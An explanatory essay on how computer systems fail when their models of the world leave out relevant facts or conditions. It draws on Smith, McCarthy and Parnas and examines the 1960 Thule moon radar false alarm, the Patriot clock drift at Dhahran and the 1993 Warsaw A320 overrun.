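# Oversimplified models of the world and the limits of anticipating operating conditions

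## How a computer system depends on a model of the world

A computer that controls something, such as a drug pump, a traffic light or a car, relies on a model, a description of its surroundings that is always simpler than the surroundings themselves. Designers used to write these models by hand, as rules, categories and numbers. In systems built with machine learning, training extracts much of the model from examples. Either way, the computer uses the model to choose actions that affect the real world, where things happen that the model doesn't include.

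Designers may therefore leave something out of the model that turns out to matter. They must also decide in advance which operating conditions the system has to cope with, and they can list only some of them. These conditions include anything in the circumstances that can change whether the system works, such as weather, load, hours of continuous use and the habits of its users. One or both of these problems have caused accidents and false alarms in systems ranging from a missile-warning radar in 1960 to driverless cars and chatbots in the 2020s.

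### What a proof of correctness compares

More careful programming removes neither difficulty, for reasons Brian Cantwell Smith gave in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). By then the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification, a branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, asked whether such proofs would make it safe to let computers decide to launch nuclear missiles. Writing for a physicians' conference on accidental nuclear war, he concluded that they would not.

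People who build a computer system must decide how to represent the part of the world it deals with. The designers of a machine that administers drugs must decide how to represent the patient, the drug and how fast the body absorbs it. They might make absorption proportional to body weight, or to skin area, or to some function of weight, age and sex. They will leave out irrelevant details, such as the patient's taste in music. Many designers of traffic lights represent a waiting vehicle as a quantity of metal over a detector in the road. Cyclists then have trouble getting a green light because their bicycles contain too little metal.

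Smith holds that a model is usable only because it is partial, and that a person or machine that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Designers are therefore not at fault simply for leaving things out. Every model differs from the world in indefinitely many ways, and most of the differences are harmless. An omission is dangerous when it is relevant, which depends on the circumstances. For example, a bicycle's iron content is irrelevant until a cyclist waits alone at a red light that changes only when it detects metal. In Smith's opening example, radar echoes from the rising moon were mistaken for Soviet missiles at an early-warning station in 1960. The station's designers had no reason to consider the moon until it affected their radar.

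Programmers write a program, which is a set of instructions for getting something done. If they want a proof, they also write a specification, which formally states what the system must do, but not how. For a milk-delivery system, the specification might be one delivery to each shop over the shortest total distance, while the program would be a list of turns and stops. Programmers write both in terms of the same model, with the same shops and streets. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification, so it relates one description to another. For this reason, Smith thought the word "correctness" was close to immoral and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

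His smallest example needs only arithmetic. Suppose the specification is:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

A programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers, A and B, until it finds two whose product is a given number C, and she proves that it meets this specification. She enters 14, expecting 7 and 2, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but she wanted proper factors and never specified that. She adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but a program that answers −1 and −14 meets the new specification too. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules out negative answers but still allows 4 × 3.5. Requiring whole numbers as well rules that out, but then the specification has no solution when C is 13 or any other prime. The program now has a condition of use that nobody had in mind at the start, which is that users must not enter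 a prime.

Smith saw some use in proofs, because trying to construct one forces programmers to state their model explicitly, and they often find mistakes of this sort along the way. His objection is that even when the program meets its specification and the specification matches what its writers intended, both still rest on a model that may not fit the world. Model theory, the branch of logic from which program verification descends, deals with how descriptions correspond to a model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of how the model corresponds to the world, nor much agreement on what one would look like. He made a partial exception for mathematics, whose subject matter is itself abstract. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) widened that exception, arguing that people can prove some complete systems correct.

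### Refrigerators and rowboats

Thinking harder and writing a longer specification may not solve the problem, as Smith illustrates with a refrigerator. A buyer needs a contract with an outside supplier that is precise enough that any product satisfying it will be acceptable. A first version might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Centigrade, a power draw of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below 100 dollars and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet these requirements, and so could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or one that throws projectiles across the kitchen when somebody opens the door. The contract leaves out hundreds of properties that the buyer wants but has never thought about.

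The conditions of use are just as hard to list. A customer might put a running toaster inside the refrigerator and complain about the temperature. Others might run the refrigerator upside down, take it into outer space, spin it at 10,000 revolutions a minute or unplug it. Anyone would blame the customer, but the contract promised 3 to 6 degrees without excluding any of these uses. Contracts between people work despite such gaps because both sides interpret them using common sense, which Smith noted the programs of 1985 did not have.

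Artificial intelligence researchers had met the same difficulty when they tried to write programs that reason about what to do. Such a program needs rules stating when an action will succeed, but nobody can list all the preconditions of even an ordinary action. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. If those conditions are added to the rule, somebody will think of more. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an inventive dunce, who proposes a bridge and then a helicopter because the puzzle does not exclude them. The dunce then rejects the official solution because the boat may leak or a sea monster may swallow it.

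McCarthy's remedy was to let the program jump to a conclusion. Let P be some property, such as "prevents the crossing", and let A(P) stand for everything the program knows about P. Circumscription adds the following rule, for any property Φ one cares to try:

[A(Φ) and every Φ is a P] implies that every P is a Φ.

In words, the only things that have the property P are those that the known facts force to have it. If a program has only the facts that a, b and c are blocks, it may take Φ to be "is a, b or c" and conclude that there are no other blocks. If it later receives the fact that d is also a block, it must withdraw that conclusion. This never happens in ordinary logic, where adding facts leaves every earlier proof valid. Similarly, if the program has no facts about anything that prevents the crossing, it concludes that nothing does.

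This lets a machine act without an endless checklist, but McCarthy acknowledges that the program treats a leak it has no information about as if it did not exist. The conclusion is right only if the known facts include all the relevant ones. Circumscription is therefore safe in puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions, but its conclusions about a real river crossing are guesses. McCarthy also responds to the suggestion that the bridge and the sea monster be given small probabilities. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before such possibilities occur to them, and a possibility no one has thought of cannot be assigned a probability, which makes it hard to handle unforeseen conditions with statistics alone.

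The conditions that designers miss can be ordinary. *Model error*, a software engineer's blog post from April 2025, uses the example of how Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of the *Atlantic*, ended up in a White House group chat. Goldberg had emailed the Trump campaign. A spokesman, Brian Hughes, pasted the email, with Goldberg's phone number in the signature, into a text message to Mike Waltz, later the national security adviser. According to the White House account that the *Guardian* reported, Waltz's iPhone then suggested adding the number to Hughes's contact card. The post attributes the error to an assumption built into the software, that a phone number in a message belongs to the sender. That assumption can fail when someone forwards another person's email, as people do every day.

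### Three gaps

A system can therefore go wrong in several places, and a distinction made by the software engineer Michael Jackson helps to tell them apart. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine that programmers build from the environment in which it will operate. A requirement is a condition on the environment. A specification is narrower, and gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. More exactly, according to Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, a specification mentions only things that the machine and the environment share, and constrains only things that the machine controls.

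In a second traffic light example from Smith's paper, cross traffic must not get a green light while a vehicle is still in the intersection. Suppose that the controller has no sensor inside the intersection and controls only the lamps. Its designers must then turn the requirement into a rule about the timing of the lamps, which depends on an assumption about how fast vehicles move. To use invented figures, suppose that the intersection is 20 metres across and the designers assume that the slowest vehicle travels at 5 metres a second. They will decide that 4 seconds of red in all directions is enough. But a tractor travelling at 2.5 metres a second will be only halfway across when the cross traffic gets a green light. Smith once saw this happen to a tractor.

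One gap is between the program and its specification. If the programmer of this controller types 3 seconds where the specification has 4, the specification is correct but the program is wrong. *Verification* means showing that a program meets its specification, and proofs can do this, as their makers claim.

A specification can also differ from what was intended, as it did for the factoring program. The problem is larger than that arithmetic example suggests, because large projects involve many intentions. Smith traces a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician has to write a program that tells a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. That program may do exactly what the technician intended without doing what the people wanted.

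The tractor case shows the gap between model and world. The specification matched the designers' intention, given what they believed about vehicles, but that belief was false. This gap can be hard to tell apart from the one between specification and intention, since "we forgot about tractors" fits either. A workable test is to ask what would have revealed the mistake beforehand. The programmer could have found 1 × 14 by thinking about her own specification, while the traffic engineers needed a fact about the road. *Validation*, the work of showing that a specification and its model fit the real task, has to deal with both gaps, and it is much less of a science than verification.

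A *specification failure* occurs when a system meets its specification or training goal but the result is not what its makers wanted. The factoring program and the traffic light are both examples, for these different reasons.

The remaining term, *operational design domain*, comes from work on automated vehicles. It means the stated set of operating conditions for which a system's makers designed it, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. It is an attempt to write down the second of the refrigerator's two lists, and listing the permitted conditions takes far fewer words than listing the forbidden ones. "Indoors, upright and plugged in" rules out outer space, running upside down and being unplugged, but it does not rule out a toaster inside the refrigerator, because the refrigerator would still meet all three conditions.

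### Systems that nobody can try out first

If neither proof nor a longer list closes the gap between model and world, the remaining option is to learn from experience. Most programs gain acceptance because they have worked tolerably well in real use for some time. Smith describes an industrial robot that forms a three-dimensional picture of a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt and reaches for it. Cameras or force sensors then detect whether the picture was right. To learn this way, a machine or its operators must notice the error, revise the model, and survive the mistake.

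Engineers use simulation when real trials are impossible, and Smith's argument applies directly to simulation because a simulated world is itself built from a model. If the traffic engineers simulate their intersection with vehicles that all travel at least 5 metres a second, the 4-second controller will pass every trial, however many they run. The trials test the program only against the model, which leaves out slower vehicles such as tractors.

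The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, made this urgent in 1985. On 28 June that year, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the panel advising the programme on computing. He did not object to weapons work in general and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He published his reasons in eight short essays under the title *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

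One reason was that the programmers could not know the operating conditions. Software that aims weapons depends on assumptions about the targets, even in details such as how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. In missile defence, the enemy would choose the targets and decoys and could change them on the day of battle. The enemy would also decide which of the defender's computers and communication lines still worked. Parnas had seen software cope gracefully with breakdowns only under certain conditions, none of which he found in missile defence: past experience predicted the likely failures, components failed rarely and independently, and the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

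No one could test the system under realistic conditions. Parnas reports that even minor software changes to military aircraft go through extensive ground tests and then flight tests close to battle conditions, yet faults still turn up in combat. Programmers then repair them in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. In a nuclear attack, there would be no time for such repairs.

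Parnas also explains why testing a sample of conditions is less informative for software than for older machines. Engineers describe a bridge or an amplifier with continuous functions, in which a small change in input makes a small change in output. Someone who has loaded a beam with nine tonnes and with eleven knows roughly how it will behave under ten. A program has an enormous number of separate states and lacks this continuity, so success under two conditions doesn't guarantee success under a third between them. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, but the larger obstacle to a proof was that nobody had a trustworthy specification to prove the software against. He also wrote that he did not know what such a proof would mean if he had one.

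McCarthy took the other side in his draft notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), arguing that no law of computer science rules out making a large program reliable without trying it in war. He wrote that engineers can build simulated environments harsher than they expect the real one to be, and can prove parts of the program correct. His example was AT&T's software for electronic telephone switching, which worked when the company turned it on although nobody had tested it end to end. By his account, it was about as long as the ten million instructions then under discussion. In a later draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he granted that the critics had found real difficulties but accused them of jumping to the conclusion that these could not be overcome.

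He was right that Parnas had no impossibility theorem, but the telephone example is weaker evidence than he thought. Smith had cited telephone connections as something companies model impressively well, and callers do not study the exchange to defeat it. Harsher simulation helps with conditions that designers can already imagine in a milder form, such as more missiles or noisier signals. It does not protect against a kind of decoy that nobody on the defending side has thought of.

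The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency, took a view closer to Parnas's. Its report *SDI* (1988) judged that dependable software for advanced missile defence would be a formidable challenge because it would be difficult to test realistically. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported the agency's warning that the software might fail the first and only time it was used. The study's advisory panel included Parnas, but also a physicist who had become the missile programme's chief scientist by the time the report came out.

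The disagreement was partly about what the shield had to achieve. Parnas held it to Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete, which would require extremely high confidence that it would work at the first attempt. McCarthy observed that a defence need not be perfect to deter. By 1988 the programme's managers had settled on a more modest aim for the first stage. The Office of Technology Assessment describes this aim as making Soviet planners less sure of how an attack would turn out, and software that nobody could trust might have been enough for that.

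## The early-warning radar that reported the moon as an attack (1960)

A missile-warning station is easier to learn from than the missile shield that Parnas criticised, which nobody could rehearse. The station runs every day in peacetime, so its operators find out what besides missiles sets off the alarm. The United States put its first one into service on 1 October 1960 at Thule, on the west coast of Greenland. Four days later, it reported the rising moon as a missile attack.

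The station was the first of three in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The fullest official account is Thomas Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an internal study for the Air Defense Command that the Air Force later declassified. The Air Force had shelved a plan for such a network in 1955, when the estimated cost was $1.3 billion. It revived the idea within weeks of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. By Ray's figures, a missile from the Soviet Union would take 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States. The Air Force wanted at least 15 minutes' warning so that its bombers could take off.

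### What the designers expected to see

Thule had four search radars, each with a fixed reflector 400 feet wide and 165 feet high. Each radar swept two flat, fan-shaped beams from side to side, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. Soon after launch, a missile settles into a fixed arc, so a computer could use its position, course and speed to calculate the rest of its path and forecast the point of impact to within 300 miles.

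The Air Force knew that other things would produce echoes, and its requirement of November 1957 asked for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Lincoln Laboratory, the research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped to choose the system's radars, also took the problem seriously. *Radar Development at Lincoln Laboratory* (Delaney and Ward, 2000) describes how a radar modelled on one of the laboratory's own was used to study echoes from the aurora at Prince Albert in Saskatchewan. The designers therefore knew of several natural conditions that might cause false alarms, but nothing in Ray's summary of the requirement covers the moon.

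Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which locks on to an object and follows it, whereas a search radar only glimpses the object as it crosses each fan. Ray lists reducing false alarms as one of the tracker's purposes. The original plan gave Thule three trackers, but budget cuts left it with none in the first phase. The Air Force approved one in August 1960, and builders finished it in July 1961.

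### The alarm

On 5 October the moon rose into the lower fan. The display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado Springs, went to alarm level five, the highest then in use. The upper fan registered a crossing twenty minutes after the lower one. A missile would have completed about half its flight in that time.

The moon could set off the alarm only if its echo was strong enough to detect. Thule's search radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres), and the moon is some 83 times as far away. But a radar's stated range applies to a target of a particular size, and larger targets can be detected from further away. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back. At 83 times the distance, the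 echo from a target of the same size is about 47 million times weaker.

The moon's size offsets this, because its disc covers about 9.5 trillion square metres. As an illustration, if a missile reflected like a target of one square metre and only a hundredth of the moon's disc reflected equally well, the moon's echo would still be about 2,000 times as strong as that of a missile at the limit of the radar's range.

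How such a distant object could look close is a matter of timing. A pulse radar sends out a short burst of radio waves, waits for the echo and measures the delay, t. The waves travel at the speed of light, c, and cover the distance twice, so the distance is

R = ct / 2.

For the moon, at about 384,000 kilometres, the delay is about 2.6 seconds. A radar looking for missiles does not wait that long, because an echo from 4,600 kilometres takes only about three hundredths of a second. It sends another pulse at a regular interval, T, and a simple receiver assumes that any echo it picks up belongs to the latest pulse. If the radar has sent n more pulses before an echo returns, the false distance is

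R′ = R − n × cT / 2.

The only available pulse rate for this type of radar, 27 pulses a second, comes from Armsnet, an unofficial technical site. It may describe equipment that the Air Force fitted in 1971, so this calculation is only an illustration. At that rate, T is about 0.037 seconds and cT/2 is about 5,550 kilometres. The radar sends 69 more pulses while the first travels to the moon and back, and 69 times the unrounded value of cT/2 is about 383,070 kilometres. Subtracting this from the moon's distance of about 384,000 kilometres leaves roughly 930 kilometres, well inside the region where a missile might be.

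The exact figure matters little, because the moon's distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometres during a month and the false distance could have been anything up to 5,550 kilometres. The official accounts do not explain how the computer located the echoes, so this mechanism is inferred from how pulse radars work. The number of echoes may also have contributed. According to Coldwarscapes (2011), a history blog, the software treated the repeated echoes as sightings of many objects.

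### Why nobody acted

Smith attributed the calm response to common sense. In his telling, officers conferred informally to assess the threat and considered that international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a book by Edmund Berkeley, who had relied on newspaper reports from December 1960, two months after the event.

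Khrushchev has a larger part in some later versions. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an officer named Slemon reasons that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader and calls off the alert. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar's signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but warns that sources disagree about whether the people in charge were calm or close to panic.

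The official records give a plainer reason. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed it. NORAD's display was designed to show where missiles would land and how many minutes remained before the next impact, but there was no such forecast for the moon. In a secret study for the Defense Department, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues also report that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, judged the alarm false.

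A military command has reasons to describe its own conduct as calm, but Ray wrote for readers inside the Air Force and cites the contractor's final report and the command's own history of those months. The other versions disagree even about the size of the supposed attack. Smith describes a large contingent of missiles, while Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a *Washington Star* article, describes only one. Fryklund also writes that the Strategic Air Command "responded quickly" but stopped well short of war, which could mean it took some precautions before dismissing the alarm.

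*BMEWS*, a technician's memoir (McManus, 1996), describes thousands of threat warnings and NORAD locking the doors of its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. In 1960, however, NORAD's headquarters was still at Ent Air Force Base. McManus worked on the tracking radar, so he probably reached Thule after the alarm and heard about it from others. His account of the engineering is more useful. He writes that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the moon's echoes did not fit those of a real threat, which would explain why the computer raised an alarm but could not produce a point of impact.

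The records therefore support the account that people doubted the alarm because impact predictions were missing. Somebody may also have mentioned Khrushchev, but the records give no sign that his whereabouts decided the question. A missing impact prediction is a reason for doubt on any day, whereas Khrushchev's presence could be one only during his visit. On either account, people weighed the alarm against other information before deciding, and a machine that launched missiles automatically at level five would have done so without that check.

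NORAD had no second warning station to consult, because the one at Clear in Alaska did not enter service until September 1961 and the one at Fylingdales in England followed two years later. It had other sensors to consult by June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip put false missile counts into its messages and the Strategic Air Command's bomber crews started their engines. Commanders could call off further action because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

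### Repairs, and more false alarms

Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. McManus describes a device called the Moon Gater, which changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half. He does not mention the transmitters, but the scheme makes sense if they changed frequency at the same time. The receiver would still be tuned to a missile's echo, which would return almost at once, but would have changed frequency before the moon's echo arrived 2.6 seconds after transmission. The operators turned the device on whenever the forecast showed the moon rising in one of the radars' sectors. It left the receivers slightly out of tune, and warning lights in the control room routinely turned yellow.

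Ray describes other false alarms that followed. Reports of objects in only one fan began to arrive, but again NORAD took no serious action. Investigators traced them to vehicles driving near the reflectors and to signal generators that technicians used to service the receivers. The staff fitted the vehicles with kits to suppress electrical noise and confined the signal generators to screened rooms.

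Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at both Thule and Clear. These alarms were harder to dismiss than those caused by electrical noise because they involved both fans, as a real missile's would. In July 1961 engineers installed a modification that stopped satellite data from triggering alarms.

Later that year a communications fault caused a more serious scare. According to Fryklund, a signal board at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters showed one morning that something had gone wrong with the warning stations, and the lines to Colorado Springs were dead. The command's chief, General Thomas Power, sent his alert bombers to the runways. In theory, duplicate circuits made it impossible for all the lines to fail at once, so losing them all looked like evidence of an attack. But the circuits all ran together at one point, where the fault occurred. Communications returned after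 about four minutes, and the bombers never took off. The designers had wrongly counted the lines as independent, which made the false alarm more convincing.

### Unknown and unconnected knowledge

Wright writes that nobody had considered the moon when designing the system. Coldwarscapes and McManus say the same, but with the qualifier "apparently", and all three were writing decades later. If they are right, the designers overlooked the moon's radar echo, which radar engineers had known about for 14 years. On 10 January 1946, a US Army team led by John DeWitt detected this echo using war-surplus radar equipment. According to StarDate (2021), the team could hardly move its receiver and had to work around moonrise or moonset. The moon was then low in the sky, where Thule's beams would later point.

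This work was fairly well known. *To See the Unseen*, a NASA history of radar astronomy, records that investigators in Hungary also bounced radar waves off the moon in the 1940s. Popular Electronics' *Radar Explores Moon* (1961) presented the 1946 echo to hobbyists as the start of the field.

Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to plan BMEWS, had some of the relevant expertise. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Before Launching Probes to Venus, NASA Had to Figure Out Exactly Where*, the laboratory aimed its Millstone Hill radar at Venus in February 1958. Even at its closest, Venus is about a hundred times as far away as the moon. The results were ambiguous, but the researchers must have assumed that radar echoes could return from far beyond the range of a missile. The same radar was the model for the one in Trinidad that served as a prototype for the BMEWS trackers. However, industry did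 most of the building, with the Radio Corporation of America as prime contractor and General Electric designing the search radars. The knowledge may not have passed from one group to another, or people who had it may never have thought of it while working on missiles.

The moon alarm therefore came from *unconnected knowledge*, a fact that somebody knows but nobody applies to the design. A reviewer with the right knowledge could catch such an omission, whereas no reviewer can point out a condition that is unknown to everyone. An astronomer shown a drawing of Thule's beams might well have asked about the moon.

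Satellites were even easier to anticipate. Sputnik had prompted the project, Millstone Hill had observed it in 1957, and the Trinidad radar was gathering data on satellites from February 1959, according to FAS's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)*. It was harder to predict how many fragments would be in orbit by 1961.

Smith rejected the idea that more careful designers would have thought of the moon. He was partly right, because engineers know a great many facts and the relevance of this one is obvious mainly in hindsight. But Thule is a weak example of an unforeseeable condition. The designers had already asked what besides missiles might return an echo, and few things in the sky are large or close enough to do so.

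They could also have found the problem without thinking of the moon. The moon passes through the height of Thule's beams every month, so a month of trial running with the alarm disconnected would probably have revealed the problem. The contractor was still calibrating and testing the equipment when the alarm came, and the Air Force did not declare the station fully automatic until 30 January 1961. A month's trial would be much less likely to reveal a condition that arises once in ten years.

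## Software outside its assumed conditions: Patriot, an Airbus at Warsaw and Ariane 5

In a trial run, engineers see only the conditions that occur during the trial, and they choose trials based on how they expect people to use the system. In three accidents of the 1990s, actual use differed from what they expected. A Patriot missile battery ran for days instead of hours, an airliner touched down on a wet runway with the wheels on one side first, and a new rocket carried software written for an older one.

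### The battery that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The L.A. Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the attack wounded 97 people and that the Patriot batteries did not fire as the Scud came down.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the computer that controlled one battery. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Patriot's designers meant it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected each battery to move often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept its batteries in permanent positions, and the targets were Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour.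 By 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

When Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time since the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The computer then ignores everything outside a small region, called the range gate, around that predicted position. An echo inside the gate confirms the target. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the echo of a real missile.

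The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, starting from zero when the operators switched it on. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, with the digits 0011 repeating forever. Patriot's registers, the slots in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the pattern short. That left the fraction 209,715/2,097,152, which is slightly less than a tenth:

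0.1 − 209,715/2,097,152 ≈ 0.0000000954.

The converted time therefore fell behind by 0.0000000954 seconds with every tick. An hour has 36,000 ticks and 100 hours have 3.6 million, which gives

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

Multiplying this error by the Scud's speed gives the distance by which the gate was misplaced. Published distances differ because they are based on different speeds. GAO's table gives 687 metres after 100 hours, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. The report's text gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which gives a distance of about 575 metres. The computer scientist Robert Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, wrote only that the distance was more than half a kilometre.

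| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

Either distance was far too large. Israeli measurements showed that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours, and Patriot officials said that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. The shift at 20 hours is 137 metres in GAO's table, and after 100 hours the Scud was four or five times that far from the centre of the gate.

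The same flaw was harmless under the conditions the designers had expected. After four hours the clock is off by about 0.014 seconds, during which an aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour flies only 9 metres.

Yet a slow clock alone should not have mattered even after 100 hours, because the prediction depends on the time *between* two radar pulses. If the computer converts both times in the same way, both are 0.34 seconds slow and the errors nearly cancel when it subtracts one from the other. Over a gap of one second, the remaining error would shift the gate by about two millimetres. According to Skeel's article, the program included a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately, but the programmers did not insert calls to it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer could then subtract a slow time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.34 seconds in the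 answer. On this account, using the less accurate conversion everywhere would have been safer. GAO does not mention the missing calls, and *Disasters due to rounding error*, a University of Texas web page, recommends Skeel's article for the full story.

The Army had two weeks' warning of the problem from Israeli data. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their batteries because they thought the recorders might cause a shutdown, but Israeli commanders used them. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli measurements on 11 February. Its officials assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours at a time, and they did not calculate how long a battery could run before it became useless. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift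 the gate, but did not say how long, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

Engineers would have found the fault if they had left a battery running for a day or more and then given it a fast target to track. GAO mentions such an endurance test only among the steps taken after the war. A test lasting several days must have seemed pointless when everyone expected runs of a few hours. Even a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, because Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

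### The aircraft that had not landed

The A320 airliner's computers had to establish that the aircraft had landed before they allowed the pilots to use some of its brakes. Detecting a landing is harder for a computer than measuring how long a Patriot battery has been running.

An airliner slows down using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can cause a crash, so designers lock them until the aircraft is on the ground. No sensor directly measures whether it is on the ground, and Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the conditions the A320's designers used instead.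 The spoilers would extend if a load of at least 6,300 kilograms compressed the shock absorbers on each main landing gear, or if the wheels on both were turning at more than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both were compressed. Pilots could not override these conditions, even in an emergency.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw with 70 people on board as a cold front crossed the airport. Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. The tower reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but its information was out of date. The wind had shifted, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10. The pilot had banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

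| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along the 2,800-metre runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main wheels touch | 770 m |
| 4 | Pilots pull the reverser levers | 1,113 m |
| 9 | Left main wheels touch; spoilers and reversers unlock | 1,525 m |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m |
| about 13 | Wheel brakes start to work | about 1,830 m |
| 14 | Reversers reach full power | 1,900 m |
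| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |

The aircraft touched down banked, so for nine seconds its left wheels were still in the air and could neither carry a load nor spin up. The crew thought the aircraft was down, but the computers detected neither of the conditions for deploying the spoilers.

Excess speed prolonged the delay, because the wings had to lose lift before the equipment for slowing the aircraft would work. Even with the load spread evenly, the main wheels had to carry 12.6 tonnes of the aircraft's 59 before both shock absorbers would register, so the wings could hold up no more than about four fifths of the weight. The Main Commission would have expected a touchdown at about 130 knots, but the right wheels touched at 151.5, and the left shock absorber did not compress until the aircraft had slowed to 136. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a wing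 at the same angle to the air produces 24 percent more lift at 151.5 knots than at 136.

Water on the runway added to the delay. The wheel brakes worked only once the wheels were turning fast enough, and they started about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The report's narrative gives the required speed as a fixed 72 knots, but according to its technical description, the brake computer calculated the threshold. The investigators concluded that the tyres had probably been aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water, from the start of the landing roll. The water was up to several millimetres deep, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. Aquaplaning tyres spin up slowly, which would explain the four seconds, although the report does not explicitly make this connection.

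The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

A rough calculation suggests that the nine-second delay could have made the difference between an overrun and a stop just short of the runway's end. Between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 knots to 72 over 1,275 metres, an average deceleration, a, of about 1.9 metres per second squared. An aircraft moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the same deceleration had begun at first contact, at 170 knots over the ground, the aircraft would have needed about 1,990 metres, and it had 2,030 metres left. That 40-metre margin is too small for such a crude estimate to settle the matter.

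The official cause was the crew's decisions. They had a display that showed the tailwind, they landed fast and far down the runway, and they could still have climbed away and tried again. The Main Commission added that the design of the braking systems, and a manual with too little information about landing distances, had affected what the crew did. It asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override but did not call for removing the locks. Looser conditions would have their own dangers, such as an aircraft swinging off the runway if it braked hard with most of its weight on one side.

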